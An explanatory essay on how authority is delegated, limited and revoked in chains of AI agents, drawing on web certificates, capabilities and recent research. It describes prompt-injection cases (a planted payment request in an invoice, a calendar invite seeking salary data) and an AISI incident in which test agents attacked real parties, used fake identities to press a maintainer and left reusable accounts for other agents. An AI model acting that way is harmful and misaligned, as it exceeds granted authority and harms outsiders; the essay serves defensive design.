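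The validator had to set the limit itself, because the issuer was the attacker. The routing standards recommend a maximum length but do not give a number, so developers have chosen different ones. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) tested three validators and found default limits of 11 for rpki-client, 30 for Fort and 31 for Routinator. With these defaults, rpki-client would reject an otherwise valid chain of 20 that Fort and Routinator would accept.

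None of the three validators limits how many children a CA may have, and *The Fault in Our Drafts* reports that a wide tree stalls all of them. Routinator now times out on a slow server after 360 seconds. If it contacted servers one after another, a single CA with 240 slow children could keep it busy for a day, even without a long chain. A validator therefore also needs a limit on its total time or work.

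Services that accept agent tokens face a milder version of this problem. Checking another signature usually takes well under a millisecond, but a service may also have to contact a server for each link, for example to check whether someone has revoked the permission. It can avoid this work by counting the links first and rejecting any chain longer than its own limit. Karp's objections are weak here because the limit can be generous. A service that accepts 30 links will rarely reject a chain because an honest partner has added a link.

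### Budgets for a whole task

Since depth says little about how far a permission has spread, a delegator may do better to limit what all the agents can do together. *Bounded Agents* proposes a delegation budget with six ceilings:

- the number of links
- the total "blast radius", a measure of how much harm the agents' actions could do
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
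- the combination of actions across different domains
- the computing cost

The system sets the budget when the task starts, and software outside the language model tracks it, so an agent cannot raise its own limits. A delegate's limits can be no higher than its delegator's, and anything the delegator has already used counts against the delegate too.

For the blast radius, the system gives each resource a score between 0 and 1:

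score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

In one example, a customer's personal record has a reach of 0.6, an irreversibility of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 1, so its score is 0.24 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.72. A shared team document scores 0.40 and a calendar entry 0.14.

By default, the ceiling at each link is 70% of the one above. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1, the next three have 0.7, 0.49 and about 0.34. Before anyone has used any of the budget, only the first agent can act on the customer record, only the first three on the team document, and only the first six on the calendar entry. An extra link reduces what later agents can do but does not invalidate the whole chain. This partly answers Karp's first objection, although the reduction may still leave an agent unable to use a resource it needs.

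*Bounded Agents* proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one link to the next. The proof covers a single chain, and none of the six ceilings limits the number of delegates. To limit what a wide tree of agents can do in total, the software would have to count every branch's usage against the same ceilings. With a shared ceiling of two irreversible actions, for example, 2,550 agents could take only two between them.

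The system gave the expected answer for all 99 test chains of two to eight links, accepting 23 and refusing 76. It also stopped an agent that tried to act beyond the depth ceiling. These results show that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that the ceilings are set at useful levels.

The larger tests mostly covered two other parts of the system. One forbids dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the organisation. The other blocks actions unrelated to the user's task. Across 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the evaluation imitated an attacker in full control of the model by inserting a harmful action into each run after the agent's first legitimate one. The protection reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6%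 to 4.0% for destructive actions, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries.

The protection also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 combinations, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them outright. The tests did not compare results with and without the depth ceiling, so they do not show how much it contributed. All the benchmarks were synthetic. The system keeps separate records for each session, so an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another got through.

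In the flight example, the airline could protect its own systems by refusing any chain with more than 30 links. The traveller's bank could forbid the personal agent from passing on its permission to pay, so that the bank deals only with a company it has an agreement with. Only a limit on the whole task would stop several agents from each buying a ticket.

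## What a valid chain of permissions does not show

A chain of agents can stay within every limit on its permissions and length and still do something the principal never wanted. Software can check credentials and rules to determine whether an act was permitted, but whether the act was wanted depends on what the principal meant, which a token expresses only roughly at best. Website certificates have a similar limitation, which criminals have exploited for years.

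### Phishing sites with valid certificates

A phishing site imitates a bank, shop or other service to collect passwords and card numbers. Its operator can easily get a valid certificate. For a basic certificate, the certificate authority (CA) checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, and a fraudster who has registered a misleading name does control it.

In the first three months of 2017, the security company Netcraft blocked 47,500 phishing sites with valid certificates, according to iTnews' *Digital certificate use by phishing sites spikes*. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically, had issued 61% of them, and Comodo, a commercial authority, had issued 36%. Netcraft's *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing* includes the example login-appleid.com-direct-apple.com.

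The browser's checks worked correctly on these sites, because each connection led to the holder of the name. But *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* notes that users often take the browser's padlock icon as a sign that a site is legitimate. The padlock soon became useless for that purpose. NetSec.news reported that the share of phishing sites using HTTPS rose from 3% to almost 25% in the year to the third quarter of 2017, and a later count in PhishLabs' *Abuse of HTTPS on nearly three-fourths of all phishing sites* put it at 74%.

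Aas (2015), then head of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, had argued before Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates that CAs "make poor content watchdogs". This seems mostly right. A CA could refuse some plainly deceptive names, but it decides before the operator has to put anything on the site, and a site with a neutral name can also host a fake login page. Blocklists like Netcraft's are better suited to the job because they can respond to what a site does. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* described another batch of suspected phishing sites, with certificates from Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services.

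### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Permissions can lead to harm even when the party that holds them is honest, unlike a phishing site's operator. A confused deputy, for example, is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for their own ends. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

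Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. A customer could choose the file where it saved debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer gave the name of the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

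Hardy explains why the obvious repairs would not work well. Limiting the compiler to the customer's own directory would stop customers from saving files elsewhere, which they had good reasons to do. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. The code was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

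The fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to state which it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. The customer would hand over a reference that both identifies the file and gives permission to write to it, instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no such reference to give.

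This works because a compiler's developers can decide which reference it uses for each output. That control is harder to achieve with a language model, which receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page in the same stream and may act on either.

### Instructions hidden in an invoice

Attackers exploit this mixing of instructions and data through prompt injection, planting text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary, and the finance agent makes the payment with its own valid credential. The bank can confirm who is making the request, but not that it originated in a stranger's email.

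The agent that reads the planted text therefore doesn't need permission to do the damage if it can influence another agent that has permission. Surapani and colleagues also cite work by Lee and colleagues in which a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent like a computer worm.

Attenuation would have prevented this payment if the system had applied it to the task. The user delegated only reading, so the finance agent should have received no permission to pay. If the user had asked the agents to pay the invoices, however, the finance agent would have needed permission to pay, and a planted instruction could have changed the account number without exceeding that permission.

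*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which Ghosh and colleagues attacked a multi-stage research assistant from the chip company NVIDIA. All 2,596 security attacks, based on 22 templates, succeeded. In another 2,800 trials, which tried to elicit unsafe content, 20% of the attempts affected the final output. The model's own training was therefore not enough to protect the system. Because the team tested only one product, without guardrails, the figures do not show how often attacks get past good defences.

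### Conditions that drop out on the way

No attacker is necessary for a task to change along the chain. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator may summarise the user's request, then give a sub-agent only part of the summary. The flight booking might have gone like this:

| Agent | Request it receives | What its token permits |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | a cheap flight to Rome on Friday that I can cancel | any travel booking up to €1,500 |
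| Agency's agent | a low-cost flight to Rome on Friday | one flight up to €1,500 |
| Airline's agent | a seat to Rome on Friday | one flight on this airline up to €1,500 |

The permissions shrink at each link, as they should. Meanwhile the request gets vaguer, so more bookings fit it. If Wᵢ is the set of bookings that fit the request as the i-th agent receives it, then in this example

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁, but W₁ ⊆ W₂ ⊆ W₃

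A non-refundable €1,400 business-class ticket is in both P₃ and W₃, so the airline's agent has no reason to object, even though the ticket was never in W₁. Real summaries can also add or distort conditions, which makes the outcome even less predictable.

Putting the conditions into the token at the start helps because later agents cannot remove them, whereas they can drop words from a message. This would work well for "must be refundable" but not for "cheapest", which depends on search results that do not exist yet when the user grants permission. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user wants the cheapest flight to Tokyo and the token has a ceiling of $1,500. The agent finds a fare of $847, but the token would also have allowed it to pay $1,499.

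The agents could instead pass on the user's original words with every request, so that the last agent could notice that the ticket was neither cheap nor refundable. But every company in the chain would then see the full request, including any private reasons in it, and the last agent would still have to interpret it correctly.

### Harmless apart, harmful together

Narrowing also restricts each permission separately. If one agent may read a confidential file and another may send email, the two together can send the file out of the company even though every credential is valid.

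Information can also leak through combinations of answers that are harmless on their own. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with databases. A payroll system might give salary totals for groups but not for individuals. If the total for all ten employees is €520,000 and the total for the nine other than the director is €400,000, anyone who asks for both can work out that the director earns €120,000. An assistant with access to a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts can similarly work out things that no single source reveals, and its user often wants it to combine them.

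Reviewing every combination of permissions in advance is impractical, because twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Many combinations are also legitimate in some tasks. For example, a ban on reading a file and then sending an email would stop an agent from emailing a report its user asked for.

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for agent systems and rated ten families of mechanisms against each. The mechanisms did worst on limiting combined use, where no family scored higher than "partial" and eight of the ten had no coverage. The ratings apply only to the literature they reviewed. Some systems do block particular combinations, as *Bounded Agents* does within a single session, but Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total use of information to what the original task requires.

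The other main gap in their review is runtime enforcement, meaning an independent check on each action just before it happens. Several research systems do this, but no standard ensures that every action in every agent system goes through such a check.

### When an agent no longer matches its certificate

A credential can also become misleading when its holder changes. Zhou imagines an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that later gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid because its key and name are the same, but whoever approved it never considered what it might do with a browser. The same can happen when an operator switches to a different model, or when someone replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version number.

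Zhou's proposal, from March 2026, is a certificate tied to what the agent can do. It is an X.509 certificate that also names the agent's model and contains a fingerprint of its tools. The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that changes if anything in the list of tools, versions, code and permissions changes. Before giving the agent access to a protected resource, software checks four things:

1. The signatures lead back to a trusted root, and no agent in the chain has wider limits than the one above it.
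2. The hash of the agent's current tools equals the hash in the certificate.
3. The resource is no more sensitive than the certificate allows.
4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

If the tools have changed, the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the new set. The user's messages don't affect the hash, so ordinary conversation doesn't invalidate the certificate.

An agent might still secretly use another model or return an attacker's text as its own work. A checker can try to catch this by running the declared model again on the same input and comparing the outputs, but how well this works depends on the model. Zhou tested nine models at their least random setting and scored how similar their outputs were, with 1 meaning identical text. Repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 on average, while repeated runs of Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169, not far above the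 0.114 for outputs from different models.

Zhou then built a research assistant from a coordinator and four specialist agents, using real calls to Claude models, and staged seven attacks, including adding a tool, swapping the model, altering a tool's code and delegating too deeply. The system detected all seven, while OAuth and a standard logging tool detected none. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs and added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute, or less than 0.02%.

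The comparison with OAuth is less impressive than it looks, since OAuth was not designed to notice changes in an agent's tools. The proposal also has gaps that the seven attacks do not cover:

- For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the name, version and public description, so a provider can change the code unnoticed.
- If a tool can run arbitrary code, the hash shows that the agent has it but not what the agent will run.
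- Someone has to report the current tools truthfully. A compromised agent that supplies its own list could send the old one.
- The system can help investigators trace planted instructions afterwards, but does not stop an agent from following them.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. They would take almost no computing time, but 520 human approvals a year for one agent would be a serious burden. Zhou suggests automatic renewal and certificates that accept a range of versions. Both save work by letting some changes through unreviewed, which the certificates were partly meant to prevent.

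### Unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs

Even when an agent's tools stay the same, it can use them in ways its operator did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described such a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. It gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools, and had the developers' safety filters for hacking turned off to measure the models' full abilities.

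In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

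AISI had allowed the agents internet access for one purpose, and they used it for others, though none broke out of its test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as distinct from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way because it had not thought that necessary for models with safety training.

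One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. So agents that had not delegated anything to one another could still pass on the means to go beyond their task.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. It is unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The conditions were also unusual, so the rate of about one run in twelve should not be applied to ordinary use. But there is little reason to expect newer models to avoid the problem by themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in later tests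 with a fully simulated outside world, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

### Checking again before acting

Designers can narrow the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what its user wants by adding checks when the agent tries to act. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. Software outside the model labels the invitation as untrusted and blocks the assistant from looking up the salary or sending the email. The software doesn't have to recognise the request as an attack, because the task covers only reading the calendar.

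Choosing where to put the check is difficult. Software close to the agent has information about the task, but an agent may find a way around a check there. The email service can reliably block a message, but the only information it has is a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to refuse all such messages or let this one through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, which take more time and work to maintain. Checks also block legitimate work, as in the tests of *Bounded Agents*, where agents completed fewer of their users' tasks.

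Tightening access after an incident can also delay work. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it restricted internet access and added live monitoring. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Automatic rules are not enough for some tasks. An agent that pays invoices has to take account numbers from documents that strangers sent, so a ban on using untrusted text would stop every payment. A person can instead compare the number with the supplier's records before the agent pays. Surapani and colleagues would require human approval for payments, deletions, external messages and other actions with serious consequences. They want the request to show exactly what the agent will do and which sources influenced it, because someone who sees only "Allow this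 action?" can also become a confused deputy.

If the 2,550 agents in the earlier example each asked a person one question, and each answer took 30 seconds, that person would need more than 21 hours to answer. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests approve them mechanically or give blanket permission. Human approval therefore works best for a few irreversible steps, and even then the agents have to wait for an answer.

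Agents could also question odd requests themselves, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. The airline's agent might ask whether the traveller wants a non-refundable business-class ticket. This takes little effort and needs no list of forbidden acts, but unnecessary questions slow the work down. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may be less likely to challenge a request because their training favours agreeing and following instructions.

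An agent's judgement is also a weak defence against an attacker who can keep trying. If an agent refuses 98% of malicious requests, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A 64% risk may be acceptable if the worst result is a bad draft that someone will read before sending it. A bank transfer would need a fixed limit or a person's approval in addition to the agent's judgement.

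## Withdrawing authority already passed on

A principal may discover halfway through a task that an agent has misread the request or is following instructions planted by a third party. By then the agent may have passed permissions on to other agents, and those permissions keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

A credential includes its expiry time, so any service that reads the credential can refuse it once that time has passed. Revocation happens after the credential is issued and leaves it unchanged. Its signature is still correct and its dates are still current, so services will go on accepting it until they receive notice of the revocation from another source.

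### How long a known error may stand

Ellison and colleagues, who described SPKI certificates, which give permissions directly to keys, saw that news of a revocation always takes time to arrive. Anyone who sets up a revocation system must therefore decide how long others may keep relying on a certificate after its issuer knows it is wrong. Suppose an issuer publishes a list of revoked certificates at nine each morning, and each list is valid for a day. If someone steals a key at 9:05, services may accept it until nine the next morning. Ellison and colleagues expected issuers to choose the interval by estimating how much money they might lose during it.

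"SPKI Certificate Theory" compared early revocation lists to the printed books of bad account numbers that supermarkets once kept at the checkout. When a new book arrived, the clerk threw the old one away. An attacker who blocks the delivery of new lists can keep a revoked certificate in use without breaking any cryptography. SPKI therefore required software to refuse any certificate that depends on a revocation list unless the software has a current copy of that list.

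For issuers who could not accept any delay in withdrawing authority, SPKI offered a one-time check. The service sends a fresh random number to a status server, which includes that number in its signed answer, so an attacker cannot reuse an earlier "valid" answer. Ellison and colleagues also noted that an issuer could instead make certificates short-lived, which always takes fewer signature checks than a certificate plus a separate status answer.

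### Why web revocation failed

On the web, CAs first published certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which contain the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The later Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check the status of a single certificate with a CA.

Certificate revocation faced a severe test in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers steal private keys from web servers, usually without leaving a trace. Certificate authorities revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the following week, according to Mutton's *Certificate revocation* (2014). Many site owners replaced their certificates but did not revoke the old ones, so a thief with the old key could still use the old certificate until it expired. Dumitraș (2014), who helped measure the response, thought many of these owners did not understand this risk.

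*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) examined about 5.1 million website certificates from 74 internet scans. By March 2015, certificate authorities had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, mostly because of the Heartbleed bug. Before the bug was disclosed, the share was just over 1%. Even 8% was too low, given an earlier finding cited in the paper that, a month after the disclosure, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so.

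The lists had become a burden. To check a certificate properly, a browser had to download the list that covered it before showing the page. The list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list, with more than 2.6 million entries, was 76 megabytes. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. Keeping a copy helped little because 95% of lists expired within a day.

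An OCSP answer was usually under one kilobyte, but the browser still had to wait for it, and a page that loads content from several sites can require several answers. The request also revealed to the CA which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. With a fix called stapling, the website fetches the signed answer itself and sends it with its certificate. But website operators had to turn stapling on, and Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were served exclusively by servers that supported it.

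The most serious problem was that many browsers accepted a website's certificate when they could not find out whether it had been revoked. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system with 244 arrangements of certificates. No mobile browser checked for revocation. On desktop computers, Internet Explorer 11 rejected a website's certificate if it could not find out the status, and version 10 showed a warning. The other desktop browsers accepted the certificate.

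An attacker usually has to intercept the visitor's connection to use a stolen key, and can often block the status check from that position, so the check was likely to fail in the situation it was meant for. Browser developers had reason to be lenient, because whenever a CA's server went down, a strict browser would have seemed broken next to one that loaded the page. Liu and colleagues still favoured strictness, partly because it would put pressure on CAs with unreliable servers. They also described a deadlock in which site administrators saw no need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked, and so few revocations made checking seem unnecessary to browser developers.

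### Lists sent in advance and shorter lifetimes

A browser can avoid both the wait and the privacy problem if its maker sends it revocation data in advance. Google already did this for Chrome in 2015, but Liu and colleagues found that its list covered only 0.35% of revoked certificates. They suggested using a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an item on the list but sometimes flags one that isn't. Mozilla's CRLite takes compression further and aims to cover all revocations. Firefox was using it by October 2025, when zhullyb reported on its progress in *How's Mozilla CRLite Going Now* (2025).

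Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes certificate revocations only as lists. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025), Aas gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not deliberately keep records of who visited which site, but it could have kept them by accident, or a government could have forced it to collect them. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

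Meanwhile the industry has been shortening the lifetimes of certificates. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set common rules, approved a schedule of lower limits. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all in favour. Helme, in *Shorter Certificates Are Coming*, sets out the steps:

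| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

In December 2026, the 200-day limit applies, though some CAs stay below it. DigiCert has limited its certificates to 199 days since February. Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days by default, and subscribers can also choose 45 or 6 days. The default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (*64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and is due to reach 45 days by 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, 2025).

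The ballot calls relying on revocation alone "untenable". Revocation works only if several parties act in time, and the ballot notes that certificate authorities do not always revoke certificates by the required deadline, but browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Certificates can also become outdated without any theft, for example when a domain changes hands. Frequent renewal also pushes site owners to automate the process, which makes it easier to replace a certificate in an emergency.

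Still, 47 days is a long time for a thief to have a working key, so browsers will continue to need revocation data. A six-day certificate expires so soon that revoking it matters much less. Neither revocation nor a short lifetime deals with an untrustworthy root CA, which browser makers have to remove from their root stores.

### Revoking a whole branch

If a CA revokes an intermediate's certificate, a browser that checks every link will reject all the website certificates below it. This is cascading revocation, in which withdrawing one permission also withdraws every permission that depends on it. Chains of agents need it too, so that if the traveller dismisses the personal agent, the agency's agent and the airline's agent lose the authority they got through that agent.

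Withdrawing authority is difficult when agents narrow tokens offline, because the issuer may not know who holds a copy. In the earlier booking example, the airline's system could refuse every macaroon that begins with "booking-7431", which would stop the whole chain. It could not easily stop only the agency's agent and those below it, because a macaroon does not show who added which restriction.

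Biscuit-style tokens are better suited to withdrawing authority because each handover adds a separately signed block. A service can cut off one branch by refusing any chain that contains a particular block, while the other branches keep working. But somebody still has to tell the service which block to refuse. Many designs avoid this problem by using short-lived tokens. In Prakash's AIP, for example, tokens last less than an hour.

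### One hour or fifteen minutes

How fast a revocation takes effect depends on who checks whom. Suppose that each party in the flight example asks the one above it every 15 minutes whether its permission still holds. The traveller revokes the permission at 12:00, just after the personal agent has asked. In the worst case, every other party has also just asked when the news reaches the one above it:

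| Party | Asks | Learns of the revocation by |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | the traveller's account | 12:15 |
| Agency's agent | the personal agent | 12:30 |
| Airline's agent | the agency's agent | 12:45 |
| Airline's booking system | the airline's agent | 13:00 |

The booking system could therefore accept a revoked permission for up to an hour. If the parties ask at unrelated times, the average delay is about half that. In general, with d links and an interval of t, the longest delay is

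d × t = 4 × 15 minutes = 60 minutes

If the booking system itself instead checks every permission in the chain with its issuer every 15 minutes, it detects a withdrawal within 15 minutes, however long the chain is. A browser that checks a whole certificate chain has the same advantage.

Direct checks bring back the problems of OCSP, though. The booking system has to reach several companies' servers, and each company learns that somebody is using the permission to buy a ticket. The system also has to decide what to do if a server doesn't respond. Refusing is easier here than it was for browsers, because an agent can try again later, and a delayed booking usually does less harm than an unauthorised one.

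Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*, argue that web revocation is far too slow for trillions of agents, which will need revocation within milliseconds. That limit seems too strict for most tasks. Their own comparison allows an agent between 0.25 and 3 seconds to act on an outside goal, so a one-second delay would often let through only a few actions. But they are right that methods that take hours or days would be useless against a fast agent.

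### An agent with two delegators

In the examples so far, each agent has had one delegator, but popular specialist agents will often have several. Suppose the traveller's personal agent and the employer's travel agent both delegate to the agency's agent, which delegates to the airline's agent. If the traveller dismisses the personal agent, the agency's and airline's agents can still legitimately book flights for the employer.

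Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its authority as long as one valid path still leads to it from a trusted starting point. If G is the network of delegations and e the revoked link, the agents that lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) means all the agents that a valid path leads to, and the backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that had a path before the revocation and have none after it. In the example, only the personal agent loses its authority. The agency's agent and the airline's agent keep theirs because the path through the employer's agent is still valid.

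Simpler methods revoke too much authority or too little. If software revokes the authority of the agent at the end of the withdrawn link and every agent below it, the employer loses two agents it still wants. If one company's software follows the chain only through its own agents, agents at other companies keep authority they should lose.

When several links are revoked at once, calculating the effect of each revocation separately can miss agents that should lose authority. Removing either delegation to the agency's agent leaves a path through the other, so each calculation finds that no agent below it loses authority. If both delegations end together, both lower agents should stop. In almost 40,000 simulated cases, adding up the separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. This matters most in an emergency, when somebody is likely to revoke many permissions at once.

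The VERA team also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each on LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent systems. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one delegator. In 320 tests, a shared agent still had another valid delegation path after a link was revoked. VERA kept the agent active in all of them, while revoking everything below the revoked link shut it out every time. Revocation confined to one company's agents failed in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary. The researchers designed the workloads, so these numbers do not show how common such cases are in practice.

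VERA's rule suits arrangements where any one delegator's approval is enough. If a payment needs two people's approval, losing either should block it. An agent also shouldn't use a surviving path to do a job that path doesn't authorise. The agency's agent may still book for the employer, but it should not use the employer's permission to complete the traveller's cancelled trip. VERA records the permission attached to each link, so a service can check this if the permissions are specific enough.

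A company can check VERA's result by verifying a signed proof, without needing the full map of delegations. Verification took a median of 0.46 seconds for a network of 2,000 agents. The company does this once, when a revocation arrives, so individual requests stay fast. VERA does not specify how the revocation reaches the company.

### Messages that arrive but change nothing

Even when a revocation message arrives, the agent may be able to carry on. Large systems often check agents' calls at gateways, programs that stand in front of tools such as databases and file stores. To save time, a gateway may keep its own copy of what each agent may do. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

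1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system puts a message in its queue.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving server stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the permission and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

A system might report success at any of the first four stages, but the records up to that point do not show whether every gateway has stopped accepting calls made under the withdrawn authority.

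To test this, the researchers set up 16 rented servers with eight gateways. Two receiving servers each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. The researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways while leaving everything else running. The receiver acknowledged and stored each revocation, but the revocations did not reach its gateways. Of 225 test calls, the 112 that went through those gateways all succeeded, and each created a real file or database entry. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of servers. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

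The share was about half because the fault, by design, cut off half the gateways. The experiment shows what happens when this connection fails but not how often it fails. It also revealed a problem with retries, because the sender treated the message as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, and nothing prompted it to send the message again. Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest, among other remedies, keeping the message pending until the gateways confirm.

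Another experiment used a live agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for ten tasks with files and databases. Its access was revoked after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent attempted 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls across 20 runs and changed files or databases 145 times. The agent passed the task's final check in only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs, so the results are better evidence of what an agent can still do after revocation than of how a competent agent would behave.

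Sending revocations by a second, independent route can help. In the same researchers' simulations of 1,000 gateways, with one-fifth of the messages suppressed, gateways that regularly checked a log allowed about 51 outdated calls each, while those with a second route allowed fewer than one. With half the messages suppressed, the second route still allowed fewer than two per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 the researchers had set in advance.

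### What is still possible to stop

Perfect delivery would not solve everything, because the agent may already have acted. Zhou and Zhang observe that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has got. For the flight booking, this could mean:

| State of the task | Effect of revoking the permission |
|---|---|
| The agent has not requested a ticket | The airline can refuse the request |
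| The airline is processing the request | Only the airline can still cancel it |
| The request has timed out | The agent cannot retry, but the first attempt may have worked |
| The airline has issued the ticket | None; the traveller has to ask for a refund |
| The agency has received passport details | The agency cannot read more, but keeps its copy |

If a purchase request times out, the traveller may not know whether the agent bought the ticket. If the traveller then revokes that agent's permission and gives the job to another, the new agent may buy a second ticket. Zhou and Zhang would therefore keep counting the first ticket against the limit until the airline confirms whether it made the sale. Services can also give each operation a fixed identifier and ignore repeats, but after a timeout an agent may change its plan and send a different request, or use another service, so the services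 no longer recognise the repeat.

A delegate can also keep working from data it copied earlier after its delegator has changed the plan, so the delegator should tell it to stop as well as revoke its permission. In some cases, the traveller may still be bound by a booking that the airline accepted before it learned of the revocation.

### Short lifetimes or active revocation

With short-lived tokens, revoking a permission mostly means refusing to renew it. One issuer has to act, instead of every service that might accept the token, and an attacker who blocks messages cannot extend a token's life. *VERA* suggests estimating the remaining exposure as

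v × (TTL + δ)

where v is the number of operations per second, TTL the token's lifetime and δ the time that the revocation takes to spread. If an agent performs one operation per second, with 15-minute tokens and a one-minute delay, it could carry out up to 1 × (900 + 60) = 960 operations after the revocation. Five-minute tokens would reduce this to 360.

Long tasks then need frequent renewals. An agent working for eight hours with five-minute tokens needs 96 of them. A tree of 2,550 agents would need 244,800, or 8.5 per second. Computers can handle that rate, but the token issuer must stay available. If agents renew halfway through each token's life, an outage of more than two and a half minutes could interrupt their work, perhaps after they have booked an outbound flight but before they have booked the return.

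Renewal is also harder along a chain. A delegate's permission should not outlast its delegator's, so each renewal has to start at the top of the chain and pass through every agent below. A delegate that is offline when its turn comes loses its permission even though nobody meant to withdraw it. Automatic renewal gives no protection against a hijacked agent unless somebody notices the hijacking, because the issuer will keep renewing that agent's token.

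Active revocation allows longer-lived tokens and can take effect within seconds. It requires that revocation messages get through and that services refuse requests when they cannot check whether a token is still valid. Browsers mostly failed to refuse in the equivalent situation with website certificates. Services that deal with agents can refuse only some requests. During an outage, for example, a service could keep showing flight times but refuse to sell tickets.

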